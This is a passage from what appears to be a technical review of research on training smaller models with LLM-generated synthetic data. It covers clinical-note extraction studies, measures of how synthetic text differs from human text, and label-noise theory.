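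The researchers wanted a model they could share with other hospitals, but a model trained on patients' notes might leak private information. So they gave Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, only the short phrases that the clinicians had marked. They had already checked these phrases for identifying details and published them. Llama wrote a clinical sentence around each phrase. The final set had 3,440 of these sentences and 300 about physical health or other matters, combined into 1,223 short documents.

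Each sentence came with one label, for the concept Llama had been asked to include, but Llama often mentioned other symptoms too. Asked for a sentence about hopelessness, for example, it might write that the patient "describes hopelessness, guilt and low energy". The only label would be hopelessness, so a student trained on this sentence would learn to ignore the guilt and low energy. Extra data would not average out this error, because new sentences would have the same gaps.

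To fill in the missing labels, the researchers ran the synthetic documents through an older program that searches for word patterns and had been developed from the same hospital's annotated notes. This raised the number of labels from 3,440 to 5,427, so at least 1,987 of the final labels, about 37%, had been missing.

The student was Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. The table gives its macro-F1 on the real test notes.

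| How Mistral Small was used | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Untrained, zero-shot | 0.60 |
| Untrained, with up to five example phrases in the prompt | 0.74 |
| Trained on synthetic documents, original labels | 0.49 |
| Trained on synthetic documents, repaired labels | 0.79 |
| Trained on real documents | 0.86 |

The two synthetic sets contained the same texts, so the 30-point difference between them comes from the labels. Training with the original labels appears to have made the model worse, since the untrained model scored 0.60. That comparison is less exact, because the untrained model answered a separate question about each concept, while the trained one listed all the concepts in a document at once.

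With repaired labels, the synthetic data scored within seven points of the real data. The difference was smaller in micro-F1 (0.85 against 0.88), which gives common concepts more weight, so the loss was probably greater for rare concepts. More synthetic text of the same kind would probably not have closed the seven-point gap, because 750 synthetic documents already gave a score of 0.78.

The synthetic data did not save any expert labelling, because the clinicians' annotations supplied the phrases for the generator and the basis for the program that repaired the labels. The researchers did gain a model that they could publish. A hospital with its own annotated notes could get a better model by training on them directly.

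For 30 of the 88 concepts that both covered, the student found a larger share of the mentions than the program did, so it did not simply copy the program. It caught unusual wordings such as "bathed the other day" as a sign of poor hygiene. It may still have learned to miss some of the kinds of mentions that the program misses.

The task was also limited to finding mentions of a concept. A mention may refer to a symptom that the patient denies, had years ago or describes in a relative. The synthetic sentences were not deliberately varied to cover these cases, so the results do not show how well synthetic data would teach a model to tell them apart.

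### Encoder models and larger language models as students

Yao and colleagues also compared encoders with larger student models. They defined seven categories of eviction, including threatened, pending, completed and absent, and separated current cases from past ones. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the "social history" sections of real MIMIC notes to fit each category. Experts checked 420 of these notes while the researchers improved the prompts. A second GPT-based system then labelled the notes and wrote out its reasoning.

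The table shows macro-F1 for the eviction categories on 140 synthetic notes, 120 MIMIC notes and 48 published case reports. BioBERT is a BERT model adapted to biomedical text.

| Model | Synthetic notes | MIMIC notes | Case reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| BioBERT | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
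| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o, optimised prompt | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

The larger students did well on both kinds of real text, and even the 3B model did far better than the encoders on the case reports. BERT kept most of its accuracy on the MIMIC notes, perhaps because the synthetic notes were rewritten from notes in the same collection.

These test notes were not fully real, however, because few of the originals mentioned eviction and experts rewrote some of them to add it. The case reports also included only eight examples per category, so one different answer could noticeably change a category's score.

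The training data behind the good results in the last column was also not fully synthetic. Student models trained only on generated text did poorly on long case reports, so the researchers made real case reports 30% of the training set. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's micro-F1 on the test reports by 30 points.

The encoders may also have been at a disadvantage. They trained on 3,000 examples with only labels, while the larger students trained on 5,000 with written reasoning. BERT models of this kind can process at most 512 tokens at a time, so the relevant sentence in a long report may have fallen outside their input.

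The encoders' disadvantage largely disappeared on the easier task of deciding only whether a note concerned eviction. BioBERT scored 0.92 on the MIMIC notes and 0.89 on the case reports, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.91 and 0.89.

Encoders can also do very well on hospital text when they train on real labelled examples. In *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*, an encoder trained on data from three Oxford hospitals classified the reasons doctors gave for prescriptions. Its average F1 score, weighted toward common categories, was 0.97 on new Oxford data and 0.98 at a hospital in Banbury. GPT-4 with zero-shot prompting scored 0.71 and 0.86.

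Encoders therefore seem to depend more than larger language models on training text that resembles the real notes, though they are not poor learners in general. Mitra and colleagues suggest that larger models are less affected because they learned more about language from initial training on much more text. A model that has already learned the meaning of "parole" may need examples mainly to learn the categories, while an encoder may rely on whatever wording separates the categories in the synthetic set.

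### Training without annotators

If resemblance to real notes is what matters, an encoder should do better when its training text comes from a generator that learned from real notes. In *Using Synthetic Health Care Data to Leverage Large Language Models* (2025), Šuvalov, Lepson and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on about 10 million Estonian medical texts inside a secure system. They used it to generate new texts, had GPT-4 mark the drugs and medical procedures in them, and trained an encoder called XLM-RoBERTa on the marked texts.

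The training set contained no human labels, but people still contributed a little. The prompt for GPT-4 included five solved examples, and a medical expert labelled 500 synthetic texts so that the researchers could compare prompts.

On 300 real documents, the encoder had an F1 of 0.69 for drugs and 0.38 for procedures. Two medical experts who labelled the same documents agreed with each other at only 0.73 for drugs and 0.48 for procedures, so the encoder was close to the experts' level of agreement for drugs but ten points below it for procedures. The experts had received only the names of the categories, without detailed guidelines, so they often disagreed about how many words to include.

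The encoder also scored close to GPT-4, whose labels for the synthetic texts agreed with the expert's at 0.75 for drugs and 0.37 for procedures. Better labels might therefore help more than extra text. The drug score peaked with 2,000 synthetic texts and the procedure score with 1,000.

Training GPT-2 on real records created a privacy problem because the model could copy text from them. The researchers compared each generated text with the originals and discarded any that were too similar, which left about 4,100 of 10,000. A hospital that trains a generator on its records therefore has to check the output before sending it to an outside company.

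In *Extracting Medical Information From Unstructured Clinical Text Using Large Language Models*, Eryılmaz, Arzideh and colleagues (2026) also avoided annotators, but they took their labels from a database at their hospital in Essen, Germany, which already stored diagnoses, drugs and procedures as codes. They sampled this information for 41,175 cancer patients and had Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, write the narrative parts of discharge letters around it. This produced 75,000 synthetic letters labelled with the database entries. They used the letters to train MedGemma 27B, a medical language model far larger than an encoder.

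On synthetic letters, the student's F1 was 0.99 for tumour details and for drug names and doses, 0.84 for diagnosis codes, and 0.63 for procedure codes. Fixed templates produced the drug and laboratory tables in both the training and test letters, which probably made those parts easy.

Three doctors and a medical student then checked the model's output on 30 real letters. An entry counted as correct only if every part was right, such as a drug's name, dose and code. The model got 93.0% of drug entries, 86.1% of tumour entries, 78.9% of diagnoses and 61.3% of procedures right. These percentages cannot be compared directly with the F1 scores. Seeing the model's answers may also have led the reviewers to accept some plausible mistakes.

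### Replacing real reports or adding to them

A hospital that already has some labelled notes can add synthetic examples to them instead of using synthetic examples alone. Ioanovici, Feier and colleagues (2025) tested both options with Romanian colonoscopy reports in *Enhancing and Not Replacing Clinical Expertise*. They had 100 real reports from one hospital and 100 that GPT-4o wrote from prompts by two gastroenterologists. The gastroenterologists labelled details such as the size and location of growths in both sets. The researchers then trained three copies of a small neural network, one on real reports, one on synthetic reports and one on an equal mixture.

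| Training data | F1 on 20 real reports | F1 on 20 synthetic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Synthetic | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Equal mixture | 0.89 | 0.99 |

Specialists labelled both training sets, so the drop from 0.90 to 0.33 must come mainly from the texts. The synthetic reports used more standard phrases, fewer abbreviations and simpler sentences. The student was also an older type of network that started from word representations built on English text. It had no earlier training on Romanian, so it depended heavily on the training reports. The drop would probably have been smaller with a modern student.

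When Ioanovici and colleagues tested the student model on real reports, adding synthetic training data made no meaningful difference overall. F1 for finding locations rose from 0.68 to 0.92, but scores for treatments and for the shapes of growths fell by four to six points. The researchers conclude that the mixture of real and synthetic reports worked best, with an overall F1 of 0.94 against 0.70 for real reports alone, but half of the test reports used for those figures were synthetic.

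Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models*, tested synthetic notes only as an addition to real ones. They used 630 notes from operations on children with a cleft lip or palate, and the task was to recognise three procedures. GPT-4o wrote as many notes for each procedure as the hospital had real ones: 86 for lip repair, 101 for palate repair and 62 for bone grafts. An encoder turned each note into numbers, and a simple classifier learned from these to sort the notes by procedure.

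The researchers measured performance with AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random note about the procedure higher than a random note about something else. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. Adding synthetic notes to the full set of real ones changed AUC by at most 0.004.

The researchers then imitated a rare procedure by keeping only 5% of the real training notes that described it, which left about two to four notes. The synthetic notes raised AUC from 0.915 to 0.929 for lip repair, from 0.935 to 0.949 for palate repair and from 0.983 to 0.987 for bone grafts. When the researchers kept 10% of the notes, AUC improved only for palate repair.

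Even the gains at 5% are uncertain. They are smaller than the usual variation between the study's ten random splits of the data, which was about 0.03 to 0.06 for lip and palate repair. The researchers also tried four amounts of synthetic data and highlighted the one that performed best. GPT-4o had copied the style of real example notes, some of which may have ended up in the test sets.

### Which tasks suit synthetic data

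Student models trained on synthetic text did best when the information appeared in specific words. Drug names come from a fairly fixed vocabulary, and both the Estonian and the German models did much better on drugs than on procedures. Doctors often describe procedures in shorthand, and even experts disagree about where these descriptions begin and end. Mitra and colleagues likewise suggest that their task suited synthetic data because notes usually name parole and probation directly.

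Yao and colleagues' student models had more trouble with timing. They confused past evictions with current ones, for instance when a note about an old eviction said where the patient "resides now". Training a separate model only to distinguish current from past evictions raised macro-F1 on that task from 0.50 to 0.91. Some of the errors may therefore come from training one model to make too many distinctions at once.

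Giving the generator real material also seems to help. The stronger results came from generators that worked from annotated phrases, real note sections, a hospital database or millions of patient texts. In the parole study, GPT-4o-mini had no real notes to work from, and the student trained on its data was barely better than a larger model without training. But the studies also differ in their tasks and students, so this pattern is only suggestive. Most of the generators, including those in the two studies published in October 2026, date from 2024 or earlier. A newer model might need less help to imitate hospital notes.

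### Results from a single hospital

Nearly all these tests used notes from one hospital or one hospital system, and some were very small. A score near 81% on 293 notes has a margin of error of four to five percentage points either way, so the parole study can't show which of its closest-scoring models is better. The colonoscopy study used only 20 real documents for testing, and the German study used only 30.

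A larger sample from the same hospital would not show how well a student model works elsewhere, because hospitals use different abbreviations, templates and levels of detail. A surgeon who read some of Cox and colleagues' synthetic notes thought they reflected the style of the surgeon whose notes had been used as examples. A student model trained on such notes might do well at that surgeon's hospital but worse at another.

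Frydman-Gani and colleagues tested their models on 309 documents from a second psychiatric hospital in Colombia. The table covers the 97 concepts that appeared often enough at both hospitals.

| Student | Training data | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | Real | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small | Synthetic | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | Real | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Real | 0.81 | 0.65 |
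| Mistral 7B | Real | 0.77 | 0.63 |

For Mistral Small, the advantage of training on real notes grew from five points to eight, even though those notes came from the first hospital. But at the second hospital, Mistral Small trained on synthetic data did better than three smaller models trained on real notes. A hospital without labelled records might therefore do better with a larger model trained on shared synthetic data than with a smaller one trained on another hospital's notes. Both hospitals were in the same country, and the same clinicians labelled both sets of notes, so the losses could be greater in another country or with different annotators.

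## Measurements of how synthetic and human examples differ

In the hospital studies, researchers mostly had to infer why students trained on synthetic text fell short. Other studies have directly measured how synthetic and human examples differ, but those differences may be harmless. To show that a difference makes students worse, researchers have to change one property of the training data while keeping its size and generator the same, and few studies do this.

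### How easily a student learns each example

In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares followed individual training examples while a student model learned from them. At several points during training, they recorded the probability p that the student gave to the example's label. They summarised each record with three numbers:

- confidence = the average of p
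- variability = the standard deviation of p
- correctness = how often the student's top choice matched the label

Here are three film reviews with invented numbers, for a task with two labels and four checks during training:

| Review and its label | p at each check | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A joy from start to finish", positive | 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
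| "Slow, but it stays with you", positive | 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| "Two hours I want back", positive | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.0 |

The first review is easy (high confidence, low variability). The second is ambiguous (high variability). Ambiguous examples tend to lie near the boundary between categories, so they can teach a student where that boundary is. The third is hard (low confidence, low variability) because its label is wrong. A plot of these numbers for a whole dataset is called a data map.

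Lago and colleagues drew data maps for four tasks. Two were classification tasks, grading film reviews on a five-point scale and finding the emotions in tweets. The other two were part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, verb and so on, and dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog barked", for example, "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" on "barked". The generators were six open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. The student was RoBERTa.

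The table gives scores on human-labelled test sets. The main comparison used four generators with one prompt, and its column shows the best score among the four. The last column shows the best score from any generator with any of four prompts. Because that result was chosen by test score, it makes synthetic data look better than it is.

| Task | Human-labelled | Synthetic, main comparison | Synthetic, best of all |
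|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 58.1 | 43.0 | 44.1 |
| Emotions in tweets | 59.0 | 40.8 | 43.5 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.0 | 82.2 | 83.9 |
| Dependency parsing | 93.2 | 24.9 | 36.2 |

Part of the gap on film reviews seems to come from quirks of that dataset, such as how its annotators separated "positive" from "very positive". On Yelp reviews, the same students scored 57.1 with the human-labelled set and 53.9 with the best synthetic set, which came from Gemma 27B and had given only 41.6 on the film reviews. That set was unusually good, though, as the other 23 synthetic sets gave between 28.3 and 49.2 on Yelp. The parsing gap stayed wide on new text, at 92.3 for human-labelled data and 39.5 for synthetic data.

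The data maps explain some of these results. For parsing, Gemma 27B generated no easy examples, so the student never found a pattern it could learn with confidence. For emotions, it generated no hard examples. But for film reviews and tagging, the maps of Gemma 27B's data looked much like those of the human data, and the students still scored 16 and 9 points lower, respectively. A data map shows how consistently a student can learn the labels it receives, whether or not they are right, so if a generator always made the same tagging mistake, the affected examples would look easy.

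Changing the prompt shifted the maps in no consistent direction, even when it told the generator to write ambiguous examples.

### Different words and lower scores in clinical notes

Data maps require training a student first. *Measuring the gap*, by Cornelius and Rinaldi, tested whether comparing the texts alone could predict how badly a student would do. The task was to find names, dates, addresses and contact details in clinical notes so that a hospital could remove them.

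Five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each wrote the synthetic notes in 30 rounds. The first round's prompt had no examples, but each later round's prompt included ten earlier notes that a judge model, Qwen3-14B, had rated highly. The synthetic notes were two or three sentences long, about 60 tokens, while the real clinical notes in the test set averaged 859 tokens. The researchers trained a separate student model for each kind of detail and counted an answer as correct only if it marked exactly the right words. The table shows F1, averaged over two encoder models.

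| Training data | Test data | Names | Dates | Addresses | Contact details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 synthetic notes | Synthetic notes | 0.875 | 0.945 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| 20,000 synthetic notes | Real clinical notes | 0.304 | 0.430 | 0.027 | 0.103 |
| 20,000 Ai4Privacy texts | Real clinical notes | 0.644 | 0.285 | 0.361 | 0.104 |
| 2,841 real legal texts | Real clinical notes | 0.241 | 0.120 | 0.225 | 0.000 |

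The synthetic notes did best on dates, where they beat both other training sets. Dates come in fairly few formats, so a generator can cover most of them. Addresses vary more, and the rule on exact words may have made them harder still. Doubling the number of these notes from 10,000 to 20,000 barely changed the address score.

These comparisons provide little evidence about how synthetic clinical notes compare with real ones, because no student model was trained on real clinical notes. The only real training texts were legal documents, and Ai4Privacy is itself a synthetic dataset, made by an unpublished method.

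Cornelius and Rinaldi then calculated 24 measures of drift, meaning the difference between a student's training texts and its test texts. One of the best predictors was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word appears in two collections. If P and Q are the two sets of word frequencies and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all the words. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the collections share no words.

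Suppose doctors write "pt" half the time and "patient" half the time, while a generator always writes "patient". The average M is 0.25 for "pt" and 0.75 for "patient". The first sum is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.75) = 0.21, and the second is log₂(1/0.75) = 0.42. The divergence is the average of the two, 0.31. If the generator wrote "pt" a quarter of the time, the divergence would fall to 0.05.

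This divergence had a correlation of 0.54 with the F1 lost by training on synthetic data, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If this is an ordinary (Pearson) correlation, as the paper's text states, differences in word frequency account for about 29% of the variation in lost F1, but a figure caption labels it a rank correlation. Measures of vocabulary variety, reading difficulty and meaning had similar correlations, from 0.49 to 0.53. Differences in punctuation and capital letters, which a reader would notice first, predicted little of the loss.

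Much of the correlation arises because students had low drift and high scores when tested on the kind of text they had trained on, and neither when tested on other text. That distinction is easy to make, but a hospital would more often need to choose between several synthetic datasets. The correlation was stronger, at 0.71, in follow-up experiments closer to that choice, which varied how the researchers put the training set together.

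In one of those experiments, the researchers mixed the synthetic notes with the legal texts. Mixtures with 20% to 60% synthetic notes gave higher F1 than legal texts alone for all four kinds of detail, with the largest relative gain on dates. Above 80%, scores stopped rising or fell. The best share could differ for a hospital that mixes synthetic notes with its own notes.

Another experiment kept only the notes that the judge model had rated at least 3, at least 4, or exactly 5 out of 5. Keeping only the notes rated 5 improved the student models' results on names and dates but made almost no difference to addresses and contact details, where they needed the most improvement. A judge model can rate each note as realistic even when the whole set is missing some address formats.

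### When distance from real text misleads

A measure of drift can even be related to the usefulness of synthetic data in the opposite direction from the one expected. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) had open models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters write training texts for sorting patents under 64 labels. They measured the distance between synthetic and real patents with a different measure, maximum mean discrepancy, which first turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then checked how this distance related to the student's gain from the synthetic texts.

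| Real patents available | Correlation between distance and gain |
|---|---|
| 165 | +0.95 |
| 781 | −0.50 |
| 1,409 | −0.73 |
| 9,566 | −0.05 |

With 165 real patents, the synthetic texts least like real ones appeared to help most, because there were far more of them. The generators either wrote new texts from labels or paraphrased the real patents. The paraphrases were closer to real patents, but the sets of new texts were 50 to 70 times larger. Once there were enough real patents for both methods to produce a reasonable amount of text, the texts closer to real patents helped more. Each correlation is based on only 14 datasets, and a distance measure is safer for comparing datasets of equal size.

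A judge model also scored 16,000 of the synthetic texts. Its ratings of technical plausibility had almost no relationship with the student's F1 (0.13), but its ratings of whether a text fitted its labels were more closely related to it (0.58).

### Narrow vocabulary and narrow content

The clearest measurements of vocabulary come from general text. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had 12 models answer questions from a dataset that also has human answers. The smallest models had 7 billion parameters, and the largest included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Schaffelder and Gatt scored variety from 0 to 100 by checking how many word sequences in each answer also appeared in the others. Human answers scored 89.2 and synthetic answers 79.6, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The synthetic answers were three times as long, which gave them more chances to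 overlap.

Vocabulary also grew more slowly in the synthetic text. Researchers describe this growth with Heaps' law,

V = K × n^β

where V is the number of different words in a text of n words, and K and β are fitted constants. If β is 0.7, ten times as much text contains five times as many different words. If β is 0.6, it contains only four times as many. A low β means that each new batch of synthetic text brings fewer new words.

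Newer models do not necessarily write more varied text. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) had models continue New York Times articles from the headline and the first three words. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and other models from 2024 used a narrower range of grammar than models from 2023, and people used a wider range than either. The newer models also seemed to avoid names, dates and measurements, which would be a serious fault in technical text. Age may not be the cause of these differences, because the newer models, unlike the older ones, had been trained to follow instructions and were given a different prompt.

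*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared four ChatGPT models with 240 human writers and reached a different result. GPT-4.5 used a more varied vocabulary than the older models, yet its texts and o4-mini's were the least like the human texts overall. Generated text can therefore differ from human text by being too varied as well as too repetitive.

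None of these measurements shows that a narrow vocabulary makes students worse. Schaffelder and Gatt came closest. They trained Llama models on answers from either one generator or four, and the students trained on four were better at predicting human-written answers. But the single generator was the same model as the student, so those students were learning from their own answers. Schaffelder and Gatt also measured how well the students predicted text, not how well they did a task.

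There is stronger evidence that narrow content does harm. In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026) varied the range of problems in a synthetic dataset while keeping its size fixed. They chose between 0.1% and 10% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, as seeds. GPT-4.1 wrote variations on the seeds until each dataset was as large as the original, and a GPT-5 model wrote the solutions. The dataset made from 0.1% of the problems had roughly a thousand variations on each of seven problems, while the one made from 10% had about nine on each of 750.

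The researchers measured fidelity, which is high if every synthetic text is close to some reference text, and diversity, which is high if the synthetic texts cover the whole range of reference texts. For example, if texts were points on a line, with reference texts at 0 and 10, a set of synthetic texts all near 0 would have high fidelity but low diversity.

| Synthetic texts at | Average distance to the nearest reference text | Average distance when each reference text gets its own match | Fidelity | Diversity |
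|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.45 |

In the second row, both synthetic texts are close to the reference text at 0, but one of them has to serve as the match for the text at 10. If a is the first distance in the table, b is the second, and κ is the average distance between two randomly drawn reference texts (here 5, counting draws of the same text twice), then

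fidelity = exp(−a/κ)

diversity = exp(−(b − a)/κ)

Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on each of seven datasets. The model's accuracy on GSM8K's test problems rose with the dataset's diversity (correlation 0.97) but had no statistically significant relationship with its fidelity. The datasets were the same size and came from the same generators, so the range of seed problems probably caused the differences in accuracy.

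Another dataset contained one variation on each original problem and none of the originals. A student trained on it did better than one trained on the human-written set, so the synthetic style did not hold the student back. The solutions may have helped, since a GPT-5 model probably explained its steps more fully than the human authors had. The answers, like those in the Game of 24, also do not depend on an annotator's conventions, so the same approach might not beat human labels on clinical notes.

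### Near-duplicates

Generators often write nearly the same example twice. Before comparing datasets, Lago and colleagues filtered out texts whose Jaccard similarity to another text was above 0.4. Jaccard similarity is the number of pieces of text that two examples share, divided by the number of different pieces across both. If two reviews contain ten different phrases between them and share five, their similarity is 0.5, and the researchers would keep only one. This filter is one reason they had to generate 3 to 25 times as much grammar data as they kept. They also needed cautious generation settings to get valid output, and these made the text less varied.

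Near-duplicates are rare in some synthetic collections. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) reports only 1,729 among 159.6 million synthetic science documents. But those documents are for training general language models. The test also finds only documents with similar wording, so two documents that explain the same fact in different words would both pass.

Near-duplicates can do harm by taking the place of different examples. In *Primus* (2025), researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on two equal-sized sets of cybersecurity text from the web, only one of which had duplicates removed. The model trained on the deduplicated set did significantly better on cybersecurity questions. For synthetic instruction data, *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) found that removing the most similar 10% to 20% of examples did not hurt the model's main abilities, which suggests that those examples had added little.

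The patent study shows that repetition does not always hurt. Yousefiramandi and Cooney had 165 real patents and trained an encoder model on the following sets, which were all the same size except the first.

| Training data | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|
| 165 real patents | 0.120 |
| Repeated copies of the 165 patents | 0.678 |
| Synthetic texts only | 0.290 |
| 20% to 30% real copies, the rest synthetic | 0.704 |

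Copying the same patents repeatedly raised F1 from 0.120 to 0.678. The copies contain no new information, so the gain must come from longer training. The encoder processed 16 patents at a time, so one pass through the 165 patents gave it only 11 updates. Without the test on copied patents, synthetic data would have appeared to raise F1 by 58 points, although the new texts accounted for less than three of them. Other studies that add synthetic examples to a small real dataset may overstate the benefit in the same way.

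Yousefiramandi and Cooney report harm from paraphrases. F1 fell from 0.136 to zero as they added more of about 400 paraphrases of the 165 patents, and they attribute the drop to a lack of variety. Their other results make this doubtful. When they had a model write about 100 new versions of each patent, the score was 0.673, almost the same as with exact copies. Training on small sets was also unstable, with scores from 0.000 to 0.532 across five runs on 781 real patents.

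### Missing hard cases

Synthetic examples often fit their labels more closely than real examples do. In *EPSVec* (2026), classifiers trained on real text were much more accurate on the output of several generation methods than on other real text. A real Yelp review may praise the food and complain about the service, and a real biology abstract may belong to two subfields. A generator given one label tends to write text in which every detail fits that label.

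Lago and colleagues trained student models on a third of each dataset, chosen either at random or for high confidence. Choosing for high confidence leaves out the ambiguous and hard examples, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much student performance suffers without them.

| Training examples | Film reviews | Emotions | Tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, random third | 54.2 | 58.9 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
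| Human, easiest third | 56.5 | 51.5 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Gemma 12B, random third | 38.7 | 39.2 | 81.1 | 22.6 |
| Gemma 12B, easiest third | 19.9 | 39.6 | 81.1 | 22.3 |

Leaving out the harder human examples lowered the score by seven points on emotions and five on parsing, but not on film reviews. Missing hard cases can make a student model worse, though the loss on emotions is less than half the gap between the scores for human and synthetic data on that task.

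A student model trained on the easiest synthetic film reviews did much worse than one trained on a random third, perhaps because most of the easiest reviews came from one or two of the five grades. The training run may also have failed. Several other students in the study scored exactly 20.0 on Yelp, which is the score for always giving the same answer if the five grades are equally common.

### Invented facts

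Language models get facts wrong often enough in technical text that experts need to check it. In *The Digital Cybersecurity Expert* (2025), cybersecurity experts who had not seen the source material answered 11,468 questions written by a language model. A senior expert reviewed every answer that differed from the model's. The team corrected 1,308 questions (11%), and the final set has 418 fewer questions than the original. The faults included wrong answers, missing context and invented facts. The checking took 672 hours, or about three and a half minutes per question.

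These questions were for testing models, so the study does not show how the errors would affect a student. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) shows this for students that write text. The researchers had 7-billion-parameter models write definitions of medical terms, broke the definitions into single claims, and trained the same models on different selections of those claims. A checking program then compared the students' definitions of 100 new terms with Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of claims in the students' definitions that Wikipedia supported.

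| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 |
| Generated, random claims | 41.1 | 47.9 | 41.2 |
| Generated, only claims that Wikipedia supports | 60.9 | 54.6 | 57.9 |
| Wikipedia text | 56.8 | 44.1 | 48.9 |

Removing unsupported claims improved accuracy by 7 to 20 points, so false statements in the training data make such students less accurate. The same program chose the training claims and scored the results. This may exaggerate the gain, because a student could learn claims that the program wrongly accepts.

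Training on human-written Wikipedia text worked less well than training on the corrected synthetic text, even though Wikipedia was the standard for judging accuracy. Learning true facts that are new to a model can make it less accurate on facts it already knows. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on facts it already knew well fell from 86.9% to 79.5% as it learned new facts from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. A synthetic definition written by the same model mostly avoids this problem because it contains what the model has already learned.

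A student model that only assigns categories does not repeat facts from its training data. An invented drug dose may do little harm if the task is to find smokers, but a lot if the task is to check doses.

### Invalid structured output

Some tasks require output in a strict format, and a small error can invalidate a whole example. In a valid dependency parse, one word is the root, every other word depends on exactly one word, and there are no loops. Lago and colleagues had to repair the structure of about 28% of the generated parse data, but they corrected about 2% of the relation names. They excluded Llama and Olmo from the grammar tasks whose format those models could not follow.

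In one of the printed examples, Gemma 27B listed only 12 links for the 13 words and punctuation marks in "The cafe owner quickly resolved the dispute between the two disgruntled customers". Because one number is missing near the end, the later ones are out of place, and "disgruntled" depends on "resolved" instead of "customers".

Broken structure is probably not the main reason students learned so little from the synthetic parses. A data map of only the sentences that had needed no repair looked almost the same as the map of the full set. A parse can pass a format check and still link the wrong words. The psychiatric notes from Colombia had a similar fault, since each label was valid but more than a third of the labels were missing.

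A better prompt and a larger generator both helped with parsing. Adding two solved examples to Gemma 27B's prompt raised the student's score from 14.6 to 36.2. Switching from Gemma 12B to Gemma 27B, with a prompt that gave easy, ambiguous and hard examples, raised the score from 24.9 to 35.9. A much stronger model might write far better parses, but the study tested no generator with more than 27 billion parameters.

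## What theory predicts about noisy and biased training data

In several of the experiments described so far, synthetic examples improved a student model quickly at first and then stopped helping, while a few human examples still made a large difference. Simple mathematics explains much of this, but the theory covers models far simpler than language models, so its predictions need checking against the experiments.

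### Random label errors

Suppose a task has two categories and an annotator gives the wrong one to a fraction r of the texts, at random. Then n of these labels carry roughly as much information as

n × (1 − 2r)²

clean labels. If r is 0.2, the factor is 0.36, so 10,000 labels are worth about 3,600 clean ones. At r = 0.1 the factor is 0.64, and at r = 0.5, where the labels are coin tosses, it is zero.

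The formula comes from work that Angluin and Laird began in 1988. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains it by comparing classifiers. A classifier that is wrong on a share e of texts disagrees with a noisy label when exactly one of the two is wrong:

disagreement = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + e(1 − 2r)

With r = 0.2, a classifier that is wrong on 5% of texts disagrees with 23% of the labels, and one that is wrong on 15% disagrees with 29%. The better classifier still scores better, but the noise has cut the gap from ten points to six. The number of examples needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so shrinking it to 0.6 of its original size multiplies that number by 1/0.36, or about 2.8.

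The theorem assumes that training picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest training labels, from a finite list that includes a perfect one. Better training methods would still need more examples when labels are noisy. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves a lower limit on the number of examples that contains the same factor and applies even to quantum computers.

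The formula applies to human labels too. In the German TikTok study, one crowdworker labelled each training comment. If those workers mislabelled a random 15% of comments (an invented figure), their 3,800 labels would be about as useful as 1,900 clean ones. This may partly explain why a larger set of GPT-5.2 labels usually gave better results.

### Errors that repeat

More data can make up for wrong labels only if the errors are spread out across the texts. Diochnos describes two kinds of label error besides uniform random flips. In Massart noise, some texts are harder to label than others. In malicious classification noise, an adversary has a fixed probability of getting the chance to flip each label, and chooses whether to do so. A large enough dataset overcomes both, but the theory assumes that every text has a less than one-half chance of being mislabelled.

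Language models can break that assumption. If a model mislabels every note about secondhand smoke, its error rate on those notes is 100%, and adding more of its labels will not help.

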